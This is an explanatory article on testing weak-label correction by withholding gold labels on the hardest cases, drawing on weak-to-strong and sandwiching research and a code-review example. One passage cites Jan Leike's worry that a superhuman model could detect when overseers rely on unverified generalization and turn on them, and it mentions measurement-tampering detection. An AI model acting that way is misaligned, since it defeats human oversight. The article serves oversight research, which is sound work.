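# Testing weak-label correction by hiding gold labels on the hardest cases

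## What hiding known answers is meant to test

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to a training case, such as "spam" for an email or "correct" for a solution to an exercise. Good labels take expert time, so developers often label a large training set using a cheap, unreliable source, then correct those labels with the help of a small set of cases that experts have checked. This is called weak-label correction. It can work very well when the checked cases are typical of the rest, but problems arise when nobody can check the cases that matter most. Many researchers expect to face this situation as AI systems take on work beyond human ability. They could not score the corrections to such cases, because they would have no known answers to compare them with. They can instead test the method on data for which they hold every answer, by hiding the answers to the hardest cases, running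 the correction, and comparing its output with the hidden answers.

### An example, and the terms

Suppose a company has 10,000 proposed changes to its software and wants to train a model to tell which are safe to run. A small language model has quickly labeled all 10,000 as safe or unsafe, making many mistakes. Senior engineers have carefully reviewed 500 of the changes. They chose short ones that each touch a single file, because an engineer can reliably judge one in an afternoon. Another 100 of the changes each run to many thousands of lines and touch a dozen subsystems, and the engineers cannot reliably tell whether any of these is safe.

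The engineers' verdicts are gold labels, meaning that the exercise treats them as correct, even though engineers make mistakes too. The small model is the weak supervisor, a role that a hurried human could also fill, and its marks are weak labels. The 500 changes with verdicts form the trusted subset, the cases whose gold labels the repair may use. The strong student is the larger, more capable model that the company will train on the weak or repaired labels. Label correction covers any method that changes, reweights or filters the weak labels, or trains the student to override them, in order to get closer to the gold labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), for example, filters weak labels by giving each one a score for how far to trust it and using the scores to decide which labels the student learns from.

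*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study in which small language models supervised much larger ones, gives the usual reason to hope that a student can become better than its supervisor. A large model has already learned a great deal from its general training on text. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some grasp of whether a piece of code does what the user wanted. The supervisor then only has to draw out the skill rather than teach it, and rough labels might be enough for that. But they might also teach the student to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

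Label correction has worked well in its ordinary form. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) used a trusted subset of the data to estimate how often cases of each true class were given each label. They then trained a new classifier with this table of error rates built in, so that it could allow for the errors. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by deliberately switching labels to wrong classes and keeping 5% of the data as trusted. Averaged roughly over eleven strengths of this noise, the classification error was 53% without correction and under 7% with it.

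That result depends on how the trusted cases were chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues drew them from the same distribution as all the others, so the error rates in the trusted subset were a fair sample of the error rates everywhere. The company's 500 changes are not a fair sample. Some flaws arise only when two subsystems interact, and a change to a single file will never show one. This problem is missing support. A distribution's support is the set of cases it can produce, and some kinds of case never occur in the trusted subset. Having too few examples is a different problem, which weighting can address. If long changes were merely rare among the 500, the company could give each one more weight, using the ratio of their share in the whole pile to their share in the trusted subset. When their share in the trusted subset is zero, the ratio is undefined and there are no examples to weight.

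### Why the data cannot settle the hard cases

The company could be in either of two worlds. In world A, the small model labels 90 of the 100 hardest changes correctly. In world B, it labels only 30 correctly. That is worse than tossing a coin, so it takes a systematic error, such as a dangerous pattern that looks like good practice to anyone who reads one file at a time. The company has the same evidence in both worlds, namely the 10,000 changes with their weak labels and the engineers' 500 verdicts.

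A correction method receives the same input in both worlds, so it returns the same answers. If it keeps the weak labels on the 100 hard changes, it gets 90 right in world A and 30 in world B. If it reverses them all, it gets 10 right in A and 70 in B. On at least 60 of the changes, the weak label is right in A and wrong in B, so any answer the method gives is wrong in one of the two worlds. Its errors across both worlds therefore add up to at least 60, which means that any method, with any amount of computing power, gets at least 30 of the hard changes wrong in at least one world.

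The trusted subset doesn't show whether the strong student's judgments of the long changes are more accurate than the small model's. The student may understand code well enough to recognize that the weak labels are wrong. But the company has the same pretrained student in both worlds, so the student's prior knowledge can't by itself show which world the company is in. Trusting the student over the small model is therefore an assumption, though it may well be a good one.

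*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the general point. Without assumptions about how new, unlabelled data differs in kind from a model's training data, no method can determine the model's accuracy on the new data. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepted the same limit on their own work, saying they would not succeed if they assumed nothing about a model's internal structure and expected the worst of the model.

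So every correction of the hard cases rests on an assumption, which can be quite specific. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, rely on overlap. In the example, some code changes have both an obvious sign of danger that the small model can detect and a subtle one that only the large model can detect. Weak labels on these overlapping cases are mostly right, so the student can learn from them what the subtle sign means. It can then apply this to changes with only the subtle sign, where the weak labels are close to useless. This works if there are enough overlapping cases and if the subtle sign means the same thing when it appears alone. The trusted subset cannot confirm the second condition.

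Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, model this situation mathematically. Their learner sees inputs *x* with gold answers *y* in a source distribution *P*, but only inputs with weak answers *y′* in the target distribution *Q*. To connect the distributions, they assume a hidden "concept" *k* behind every answer. Given the input and the concept, the right answer follows the same rule in both, p(y|x,k) = q(y|x,k), and source and target differ in how often each concept comes up. Even under these assumptions, they proved that two popular approaches, training directly on the weak labels and having the strong model rewrite them first, keep an error that no amount of extra data removes. A third procedure does converge on the right answers, but they call it idealized and doubt that it is practical. Their framework also gives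 the inputs the same distribution in source and target, so it does not cover the company's main problem, missing support in the inputs.

Telling the company which world it lives in would not be enough either, because a correction method has to get the location of the mistakes right as well as their number. Burns and colleagues took datasets with known answers and flipped exactly as many labels as a particular weak model had got wrong. They flipped random cases, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the cases on which a well-trained strong model was least sure. The label sets all had the same accuracy, but the students trained on them performed very differently. In a simpler experiment, students largely avoided copying random errors, but improved little on the supervisor when its errors followed a pattern they could easily reproduce.

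### The test, step by step

An assumption that cannot be confirmed on the data at hand can still be tested on other data where the answers are known.

1. Start with a dataset in which every case has a gold label. Exam questions and chess puzzles are convenient, because the answers come with them.
2. Rank the cases by difficulty, for example by how often human players fail a chess puzzle.
3. Choose a difficulty cut-off and hide the gold labels of all cases above it. These are the hidden cases. The trusted subset comes from below the cut-off.
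4. Have the weak supervisor label everything. That includes the trusted cases, so that the correction method can compare weak and gold labels where it has both. The supervisor must not have learned from the hidden labels itself.
5. Run the correction method, and settle all of its options before anyone looks at a hidden answer.
6. Reveal the hidden gold labels and score the corrected labels against them, or score the student that trained on the corrected labels.

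The company could do this with a pile of older code changes whose flaws are now known. It would hide what it knows about the longest ones, have the small model mark the whole pile, and apply the correction it plans to use on the new pile. Comparing the results with the hidden answers would then show whether the old pile was more like world A or world B, and whether the method's assumption held there.

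The labels hidden in such a test exist but are withheld, whereas the company's 100 hardest new changes have no labels at all. The test is still informative because the method works without the labels in both cases. But withheld labels exist only because some person or process could produce them, so the hidden cases are never beyond human reach, however hard they look compared with the trusted ones. Burns and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that nobody will have true labels for superhuman tasks, meaning tasks on which no available human can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and that they allowed themselves such labels for scientific purposes and for scoring. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) explained in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* that labelling a few of the hard cases does not avoid the problem, since people's failure to understand these cases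 is what makes them hard.

### Where the design comes from

The idea of involving the best judges only at the end is older than the work on weak labels. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed to "sandwich" a model between people who know less than it does about a task and people who know more. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model. In a comment under the post, Ajeya Cotra endorsed a strict reading in which the model is trained without any data from the experts.

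In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experiment, using the existing answers of two question-answering datasets in place of the experts. They wanted methods that would work on the first attempt, without feedback from experts. Sandwiching requires participants who are weaker than the model, and the experiment showed how easily that premise can fail. In each of the two groups of five, one person working without the model scored far above the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions) and also beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues therefore left both people out of the results.

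Burns and colleagues then replaced the weaker humans with small models, which made the experiments fast and cheap. In their main setup, the weak supervisor labels all the student's training cases, easy and hard, and the student sees no gold labels. They also described a semi-supervised version, in which the easy cases have reliable labels and the hard cases, which the supervisor cannot judge, have none. They called this problem easy-to-hard generalization, a term that now means performing well on hard cases after training with gold labels only on easy ones. The datasets of Roger and colleagues, from a few months earlier, already had a trusted easy part and an untrusted harder part, with the ground truth for both reserved for scoring.

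A test of label correction combines the two setups of Burns and colleagues by using gold labels on easy cases and weak labels on all cases, and it inherits a difficulty from each. They described the semi-supervised setup as a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change between training and use but the rule linking inputs to answers does not. Their main setup had more to do with noisy labels and changes in the rule itself. They could not say which would be more relevant to superhuman models.

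### Two questions

Hiding gold labels on the hardest cases tests whether the method extrapolates, meaning that it repairs the weak labels on those cases after seeing gold labels only for easier ones. Researchers disagree about how well training on easy cases carries over to hard ones, even in the simpler setting without weak labels. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes some studies in which training on easy data worked almost as well on hard test cases as training on hard data, and another in which the hardest examples brought the largest gains and the easy ones very little. Many of these studies also used only a coarse split into easy and hard.

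Success on the hidden cases also may not predict anything about superhuman tasks. A good score shows that a method generalized from short code changes to long ones that humans could still judge with effort. Extending that result to changes no human can judge is a further extrapolation that needs its own evidence, which is missing, and the two situations are known to differ in more than difficulty. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI study, said in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that using these methods where no ground truth exists means taking, to some extent, a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he was not a fan of doing so. He worried partly that a superhuman model should be able to tell when its overseers are taking the leap, which would make that a natural moment for it to turn on them. He allowed that extremely expensive evaluation might still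 settle a few rare cases.

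## Choosing which cases lose their gold labels

The company must decide what counts as hard before it hides any gold labels. It could rank its old code changes by length, by the minutes an engineer needed for each, by a senior engineer's opinion, or by how many small models misjudged them. Each ranking would select a different set of changes, and a correction method might do well on one set and badly on another.

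### Ways to rank difficulty

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses seven measures of difficulty for questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. Three rest on human judgment: the question's school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, and the kind of thinking the question calls for, from remembering a fact to evaluating. These ratings are easy to obtain if an exam board has already recorded them, but they are coarse. School grade depends on when the curriculum covers a topic as well as on how hard the question is.

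Records of how people performed give a finer ranking. The chess site Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the player and the puzzle, and rates both using Elo, the points system for ranking chess players. Burns and colleagues used these ratings but cautioned that a rating measures the difficulty of the puzzle's whole sequence of moves, while their models only had to find the first one. They also noted that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

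Most datasets have no such records. Burns and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare many pairs of questions, picking the easier of each, and computed Elo scores from its choices. The scores matched human difficulty levels better in competition mathematics than in some language tasks. They also tended to rank long questions as harder, even though the extra context may make those easier for small models. Later evidence suggests that language models are poor judges of human difficulty. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to predict how hard students had found exam questions. The average rank correlation between the predictions and the students' results was 0.28, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44).

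Surface features are easier to collect. Hase and colleagues counted the words in the question, the characters in the answer and the reasoning steps in a worked solution. Question length can be measured without judges or answers, but it can be a very weak predictor of difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used it to predict the difficulty of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.15 with difficulty for students, and between 0.19 and 0.30 with the success rates of five model configurations.

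Cases can also be ranked by how models perform on them. Burns and colleagues trained models of increasing size on gold labels, tested them on cases they had not trained on, and rated each case by the smallest model that got it right along with every larger model. With four models, W1 to W4, in order of size, a case that only W2 gets wrong is rated at W3's level. Hase and colleagues' only model-based measure instead averages the probability that models assign to the right answer after training on increasing amounts of data. They computed it with four models of about 7 billion parameters, then tested a 70-billion-parameter model on the cases that were hard for the smaller ones, to imitate humans who cannot label the problems they want a strong model to solve.

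### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method that educational testers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. In its simplest form, the Rasch or one-parameter model, each test-taker has one ability number and each question one difficulty number:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the chance, so the zero point is arbitrary. To fit the model, researchers mark every answer right or wrong and find the abilities and difficulties that best explain the pattern. Elo ratings follow the same curve, with about 174 points to one unit.

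If every test-taker has answered every question, the one-parameter model ranks the questions in the same order as a simple count of wrong answers. The model is still useful because it places abilities and difficulties on one scale, which helps show where a particular weak supervisor starts to fail. But it fits yes-or-no labels poorly on very hard cases, because it predicts almost no correct answers where guessing alone would get half right.

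*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* applied the method with language models as the test-takers. The researchers used public leaderboard results for six datasets, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each. They also tried versions with extra parameters for guessing and for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. These often gave odd results, and one rated questions that no model could answer as only moderately difficult, so the researchers kept the one-parameter version. Refitting it on random subsets of the models, some as small as a quarter of the total, barely changed the order of the questions, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. The ranking is therefore stable for models like those on the leaderboard, though different questions might be hard for later models.

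### How far the rankings disagree

The researchers then compared this model-based difficulty with human ratings and surface features. Most correlations were weak, and some were negative. The table shows the two highest and several negative ones, including some from two smaller datasets outside the main six.

| Dataset | Measure | Rank correlation with model-based difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
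| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Answer length | −0.14 |
| GPQA-Extended (graduate-level science) | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | Answer length | −0.28 |

The 0.56 is less certain than the other numbers, because a figure caption in the same paper describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative. The MATH numbers also cover only the hardest of that dataset's levels, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken correlations.

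Individual questions show the mismatch too. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it forwards fell in the hardest tenth of its dataset, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A college question about classifying a new enzyme fell in the easiest tenth.

Other studies also found weak agreement. When Li and colleagues fitted the one-parameter model to their 21 models' answers, the resulting difficulty estimates had a correlation with difficulty for students that ranged from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Over 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions that were hardest for students. This partly explains the 0.13, since questions are hard to rank by difficulty when nearly every model finds most of them easy. *RIDE* (2025), which used 35 models on competition mathematics, reported a correlation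 of 0.34. Disagreement among human graders is no better a guide. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic grading of short answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed on a question and how well language models graded it.

The mismatch may grow as models improve. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success from its internal activations and compared the predictions with difficulty for students. The correlation fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high.

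Human measures of difficulty still carry some information. Hase and colleagues found that their measures correlated only weakly with one another, yet for almost every measure, a 70-billion-parameter model did worse on the questions rated harder. A measure can pick out a group of cases that is harder on average even if it ranks the individual cases badly. That may be good enough for choosing a group whose gold labels will be hidden, but some easy cases will lose their labels and some hard ones will stay in the trusted subset.

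### Which ranking suits the test

A correction method learns how far to trust the weak labels from the cases that keep their gold labels. The hidden cases should therefore be the ones where the weak supervisor's reliability changes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 85% of cases below the difficulty cut-off and 84% above it, and makes the same kinds of mistake on both sides. What the method learned from the easy cases then still holds on the hard ones, so a good score is little evidence that the method can extrapolate. The test is much more demanding if the supervisor's accuracy drops to 55% above the cut-off, or if a new kind of mistake appears there.

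The cases that lose their gold labels need not be hard for the strong student. If the student could not solve them even after training on their gold labels, the test would have little room to show that a correction helped. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which human annotators were right 60% of the time and a language model trained without their labels was right 80% of the time. Cases like these are good candidates for hiding if humans are the weak supervisors. Difficulty averaged over thousands of leaderboard models is less suitable because it may not match what is hard for the particular supervisor in the experiment.

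The company's gold labels stop where engineers can no longer judge a change, and its weak labels get worse where changes are too hard for the small model. If the weak supervisor were a hurried engineer, the time a careful review takes might predict both. With a small model, the low correlations above mean that the weak labels might be about as accurate on the changes people find hard as on the others. It seems best to choose the hidden cases by a human measure of difficulty, since that is how gold labels run out in practice, and then to check on a separate batch whether the supervisor's accuracy changes at the cut-off. If it doesn't, choosing the cases that small models find hard would make a harder test.

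### Rankings that already use the answers

Ranking cases by which models get them right requires the gold labels, because someone has to mark the models' answers. Elo ratings and exam statistics need them too, to mark the people. In all of these cases the hidden answers influence the experiment before the correction method has even run. (They can also get in during development, which is a separate problem.)

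The effect can be large. Suppose W2, from the four-model example, is also the weak supervisor, and the researchers hide every case rated above W2's level. By definition, W2 is right on all the trusted cases, so they contain no weak-label mistakes to learn from. W2 is also wrong on every hidden case rated at W3's level. If the labels are yes-or-no, a model could get all of those cases right by reversing the weak label, without understanding the task. Using separate models for ranking and supervising reduces this problem, but may not remove it if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

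Questions with wrong gold labels also end up among the hard cases, because a capable model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports a manual check for this, which found five mislabelled questions in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, under 4% of that group, and no sign of systematic mislabelling in the other datasets. This share is small, but it could still matter when two correction methods differ by only a few points.

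Another drawback of a ranking that needs answers is that the company could use it on the old changes but not on the new ones. The company can measure length, the number of subsystems touched and review time for both sets, so it can apply the same cut-off to each.

A model's internal activations may also predict how hard a problem is for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple predictor that takes those activations as input, on 640 AMC problems whose difficulty for students was known. On new problems, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' results, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 when they trained it to predict the model's own success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reported 0.88 for AMC problems and 0.58 for GSM8K problems whose ratings came from models, although the datasets in that comparison also differed. A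 trained probe can rank new problems without their answers, but it would have to extrapolate to problems harder than any that people have attempted.

### Where to put the cut-off

A single cut-off puts every case in either the trusted pool or the hidden set, but researchers can also leave a gap in difficulty between the two. For measures such as question length, Hase and colleagues called cases below the 30th percentile easy and those above the 70th hard, and left out the rest. In their chess experiments, Burns and colleagues trained on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300 and tested separately on puzzles rated above 2,000. By the Elo formula, a player with an even chance of solving a puzzle rated 1,300 would have less than a 2% chance of solving one rated 2,000.

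Leaving a gap in difficulty between the gold-labelled cases and the hidden ones limits the damage from an imprecise ranking, since a case has to be badly misplaced to land on the wrong side. It also tests extrapolation over a greater distance. But the company's real pile has no gap, and many of its unlabelled changes will be only slightly longer than the ones its engineers could check. A sharp cut-off matches this better, although a good average score may then come mostly from cases near the cut-off. Scoring the hidden cases in bands, by their distance from the cut-off, would show whether it does. If researchers leave a gap, they should state whether the middle cases stay in the training data with their weak labels, because training on those cases may help the student generalise to the hard ones.

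Whether researchers hide every hard label or leave a few also matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the small model was right on 90 of the 100 hardest changes in world A and on 30 in world B. If the company had gold labels for just five of those changes, chosen at random, the weak labels would match at least four of them 92% of the time in world A and only 3% of the time in world B. So even a handful of hard gold labels can resolve most of the uncertainty that remains with only easy ones. Experiments with no hard gold labels and with a few are both worth running, since a company might be able to pay for a few very expensive reviews, but researchers should report them separately. An imprecise ranking can leave some hard cases in the trusted subset, which accidentally turns an experiment with no hard gold labels into one with a few.

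### Keeping other things constant

Difficulty often changes together with something else. To test a wide gap in difficulty, Hase and colleagues trained models on third-grade science questions from one dataset and tested them on college questions from another. The subjects and sources of the questions changed along with the grade, so difficulty alone may not explain a drop in score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, they avoided ranking by answer length because "yes" has three letters and "no" has two, which would have put all the questions with one answer on one side of the cut-off.

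Less obvious differences can matter too. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods meant for tasks beyond human ability, including ones that train only on easy cases, on datasets designed to challenge them. Some datasets had a prominent feature unrelated to the truth, which worsened the performance of all the methods. In others, one answer was much more common than the other, which sometimes worsened performance. The paper concludes that earlier tests on tidier data may have overstated how well such methods work.

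To isolate difficulty, researchers can set the cut-off within each subject, for example by hiding the gold labels on the hardest 30% of algebra questions and the hardest 30% of geometry questions. They can also keep the question format and the share of each answer the same in the questions that lose their gold labels and those that keep them. But long code changes also differ from short ones in other ways, such as which subsystems they touch and how often they are unsafe. A matched experiment shows the effect of difficulty alone, while an unmatched one is closer to what the company faces, so researchers have good reason to run both.

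### Building the full-range control

A method may score poorly on the hidden cases because it failed to extrapolate, because it is weak in general, or because it had too few gold labels. The full-range control helps separate these causes by repeating the experiment with a trusted subset of the same size drawn from all difficulties, excluding the cases that will be scored. The extrapolation loss is the control's score minus the score with only easy cases trusted.

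Suppose the old pile has 10,000 changes, of which 2,000 are above the cut-off. The researchers set aside 1,000 of the hard ones for scoring. In the main run, the method gets gold labels for 500 easy changes. In the control, it gets them for 400 easy and 100 hard changes, so that hard changes make up a fifth of the trusted subset, as they do in the whole pile. Drawing 500 at random from the remaining 9,000 would give only about 56 hard ones, because the researchers have already set aside half of the hard changes. Both runs use the same weak labels, student and training settings. If the control gets 82% of the scored changes right and the main run gets 70%, the extrapolation loss is 12 points. If both get 60%, the loss is zero, but the method needs more than hard examples to improve its accuracy.

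Burns and colleagues did something close to this in their experiments without weak labels. On their language tasks, they trimmed the training set for each difficulty cut-off to the number of examples available at the lowest level, and they tested every model on the same cases. The run with no cut-off serves as the control. In their chess experiment, they trained on 50,000 puzzles for most cut-offs but could find only 25,000 for the lowest, so a worse result there might reflect the smaller sample.

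Hase and colleagues instead compared training sets of only easy cases with equally large sets of only hard cases. This comparison shows how useful an easy label is relative to a hard one, whereas the full-range control shows what is lost when an ordinary mixed sample is missing its hard cases.

Either comparison uses up hard cases, which are often scarce. Hase and colleagues had 603 college-level questions for both training and testing, so most of their training runs used only 160 examples. They repeated each experiment with five random draws of training data. Even so, for one dataset with 427 hard questions, their 95% interval for the share of the gap closed by training on easy questions ran from below zero to above one.

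## Correction methods and what each assumes about the hidden cases

A correction method has gold labels only for cases below the difficulty cut-off, so it must rely on something staying the same above it. For some methods, this is the weak supervisor's error rate. Others rely on the predictions of a model trained on the easy cases, a warning sign that tends to go with wrong labels, or what the strong student has already learned. The company could try any of these methods on its 100 hardest code changes, and each could fail there for a different reason.

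### Noise matrices

The simplest assumption is that the weak supervisor confuses the classes at fixed rates. These rates form a noise matrix, C, where C_ij is the probability that a case with gold label i gets weak label j. The company's matrix would have one row for safe changes and one for unsafe changes, each listing the shares that the small model marks safe and unsafe.

Gold Loss Correction, which Hendrycks and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, uses a large weakly labelled dataset and a small trusted subset to train a classifier that predicts gold labels.

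1. Train a model on the weakly labelled cases to predict the weak label. For each input x, it gives a probability for every possible weak label.
2. Take the trusted cases whose gold label is i and average the model's predictions over them. The averages form row i of C. If the model gives the trusted unsafe changes an average 12% chance of the weak label "safe", that entry is 0.12.
3. Train a new model, g, to predict the gold label. On trusted cases, compare g(x) with the gold label directly. On all other cases, compute Cᵀg(x), which turns probabilities for the gold label into probabilities for the weak label, and compare the result with the weak label.

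After training, g(x) gives the corrected answer without the matrix. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged probabilities in step 2 because counting only the model's top choices gave a badly biased matrix.

Step 2 assumes that the weak label adds no information about the gold label once we know the input. This is reasonable for a small model that reads the code and has no access to the engineers' verdicts. Step 3 needs a much stronger assumption, that the chance of an error depends only on the class. An unsafe change of 20 lines and an unsafe change of 20,000 lines would then be equally likely to be marked "safe". The method relies on this assumption beyond the cut-off, where the trusted subset can't show whether it holds.

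As an example of this assumption failing, suppose half of the easy cases and half of the hard cases are unsafe, and the small model flips 5% of labels on easy cases and 40% on hard ones, regardless of class. If all the trusted cases are easy, C has 0.95 on its diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere. A weak label taken on its own then looks 95% likely to be right, but on hard cases it is right only 60% of the time.

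Log loss measures the cost of this overconfidence. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the answer that turns out to be right, and its unit is the nat. On the hard cases, the easy-only matrix gives

0.6 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 0.03 + 1.20 = 1.23 nats.

The table compares this matrix with others, including one estimated from an equal mix of easy and hard cases, whose average flip rate is 22.5%.

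| Source of the matrix | Flip rate in the matrix | Log loss on hard cases | Log loss on easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases only | 5% | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| Equal mix of easy and hard | 22.5% | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Hard cases only | 40% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| None (always answer 50%) | – | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The equal mix is the full-range control. The extrapolation loss is therefore the difference in log loss, 1.23 minus 0.75, or 0.48 nats, and it comes from missing support. The remaining 0.08 nats between 0.75 and 0.67 come from the false assumption that noise depends only on class. More trusted cases would not remove them, because a single matrix cannot represent two flip rates. Even the mixed matrix does slightly worse on the hard cases than answering 50% every time.

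If the company only used the matrix to interpret each weak label, accuracy on the hard cases would stay at 60% whichever of the three matrices it chose, because all three make the weak label the more likely answer. The wrong matrix does harm when it is used to train the student. Suppose the student is certain that a hard change is unsafe, but the weak label is "safe". With the easy-only matrix, its loss is 3.00 nats, against 0.05 if it had agreed with the label. With the correct matrix for hard cases, the two losses are 0.92 and 0.51. The wrong matrix therefore makes the extra loss for disagreeing with the weak label about seven times too large.

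The company could estimate a separate matrix for each band of difficulty and extend the trend. If the flip rate rises steadily with length among the 500 trusted changes, it may keep rising beyond them. Assuming that the trend continues is weaker than assuming a constant rate, but there is no reason to expect flaws that arise only when two subsystems interact to follow a trend estimated from single-file flaws.

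Mistakes by real models also differ from random flips. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weak model with fixed outputs is right on some inputs and wrong on others, with no random process corrupting its labels. A class-wide error rate therefore gives the average but doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their correction on labels from a weak image classifier that was right 40% of the time on CIFAR-10. With 1% of the data trusted, the correction lowered the final error only from 28.3% to 26.9%, though with 10% trusted it lowered the error from 25.9% to 19.2%. They had flattened the classifier's probabilities and drawn the weak labels at random from them, which probably made the mistakes more random than a weak supervisor's usually are.

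Newer methods mostly try to estimate the matrix without gold labels. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) uses only noisy labels. It still assumes that noise depends only on class, and also that each noisy label is more likely for its own class than for any other. The hard changes in world B, where the small model is right only 30% of the time, would break that second condition. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains a model on a subset of the data whose labels look clean, then uses its predictions in place of the missing gold labels. If the clean-looking cases are mostly easy, the model has to extrapolate to the hard ones before anyone can estimate the matrix.

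*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods in this family did much worse when the noise depended on the individual image than when it affected all classes equally. Their estimates also got worse once more than half of the labels were wrong.

### Reweighting the weak labels

Biquality learning trains a classifier on two datasets at once, one trusted and one untrusted. One approach leaves the weak labels unchanged and weights the weakly labeled cases so that training on them resembles training on trusted ones.

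Write P_T for the trusted distribution and P_U for the untrusted one. The ideal weight for an input x with label y is the joint ratio:

β(x, y) = P_T(x, y) / P_U(x, y) = [P_T(y|x) / P_U(y|x)] × [P_T(x) / P_U(x)]

The first bracketed factor, the conditional ratio, compares how likely the label is for a given input under trusted and untrusted labelling. The other factor compares how common the input is in the two datasets.

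In *Importance Reweighting for Biquality Learning*, Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2020) assume that each input is equally common in the trusted and untrusted data, so the weights depend only on how probable each label is given the input. They train one classifier on the trusted data and another on the untrusted data. To weight a weakly labelled case, they divide the probability the trusted-data classifier gives its weak label by the probability the untrusted-data classifier gives it. If a short change has the weak label "safe" and the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9, the label gets a weight of one third. Trusted cases get a weight of 1, and a final classifier is trained on both sets of cases.

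In *Biquality Learning*, Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2023) restore the missing factor, P_T(x) / P_U(x). They train a third classifier to predict from the input alone whether a case belongs to the trusted dataset, then multiply its odds by the ratio of untrusted to trusted cases to estimate the factor.

For the company, this factor removes the cases that need correcting. The trusted subset contains no long changes, so P_T(x) and the joint ratio are both zero for every long change. In practice the classifier will output a small number instead of zero. With 500 trusted and 9,500 untrusted changes, a 0.1% estimated chance of being trusted gives a factor of (0.001 / 0.999) × 19, or about 0.02. The 100 hardest changes together would then count about as much as two ordinary ones.

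The method is working as intended. It requires every kind of trusted case to occur among the untrusted ones too, which is true for the company, and it makes the weighted data resemble the trusted distribution, which Nodet and colleagues define as the distribution of interest. But the company is interested in the long changes, and weighting trusted cases to resemble those would mean dividing by zero, because the trusted set contains none.

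Capping the weights avoids the division by zero. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that ordinary weights can grow without limit where training data are sparse. It uses a relative ratio instead:

w(x, y) = p_test(x, y) / [α p_test(x, y) + (1 − α) p_train(x, y)]

The weight can never exceed 1/α, so it is at most 10 when α = 0.1. This cap makes training more stable when few hard cases have gold labels, but it cannot help when none do.

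Using only the conditional ratio keeps the hard cases in training but requires extrapolation. The denominator needs none, because weak labels exist at every difficulty, but the numerator comes from a classifier trained on gold labels for easy cases only. Suppose a long change has a flaw in how two subsystems interact, and the small model has marked it safe. A classifier trained on single-file changes may miss the flaw and give "safe" a probability of 0.95. If the untrusted-data classifier also gives 0.95, the wrong label keeps its full weight of 1. The conditional ratio is therefore reliable on the hidden cases only to the extent that the gold-label classifier generalizes from easy cases to hard ones.

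Even perfect weights would only reduce the influence of a wrong label, without supplying the right one. If the small model marks every flaw of this kind as safe, no weighting of its labels will produce an example marked unsafe.

The 2023 paper also describes a way to avoid the zeros. It reduces each labelled case to a single number, such as a classifier's loss on it, and computes the ratio of trusted to untrusted cases at each value. A long change then gets the same weight as short changes with the same loss. The method assumes that a given loss is equally good evidence of a wrong label at every difficulty.

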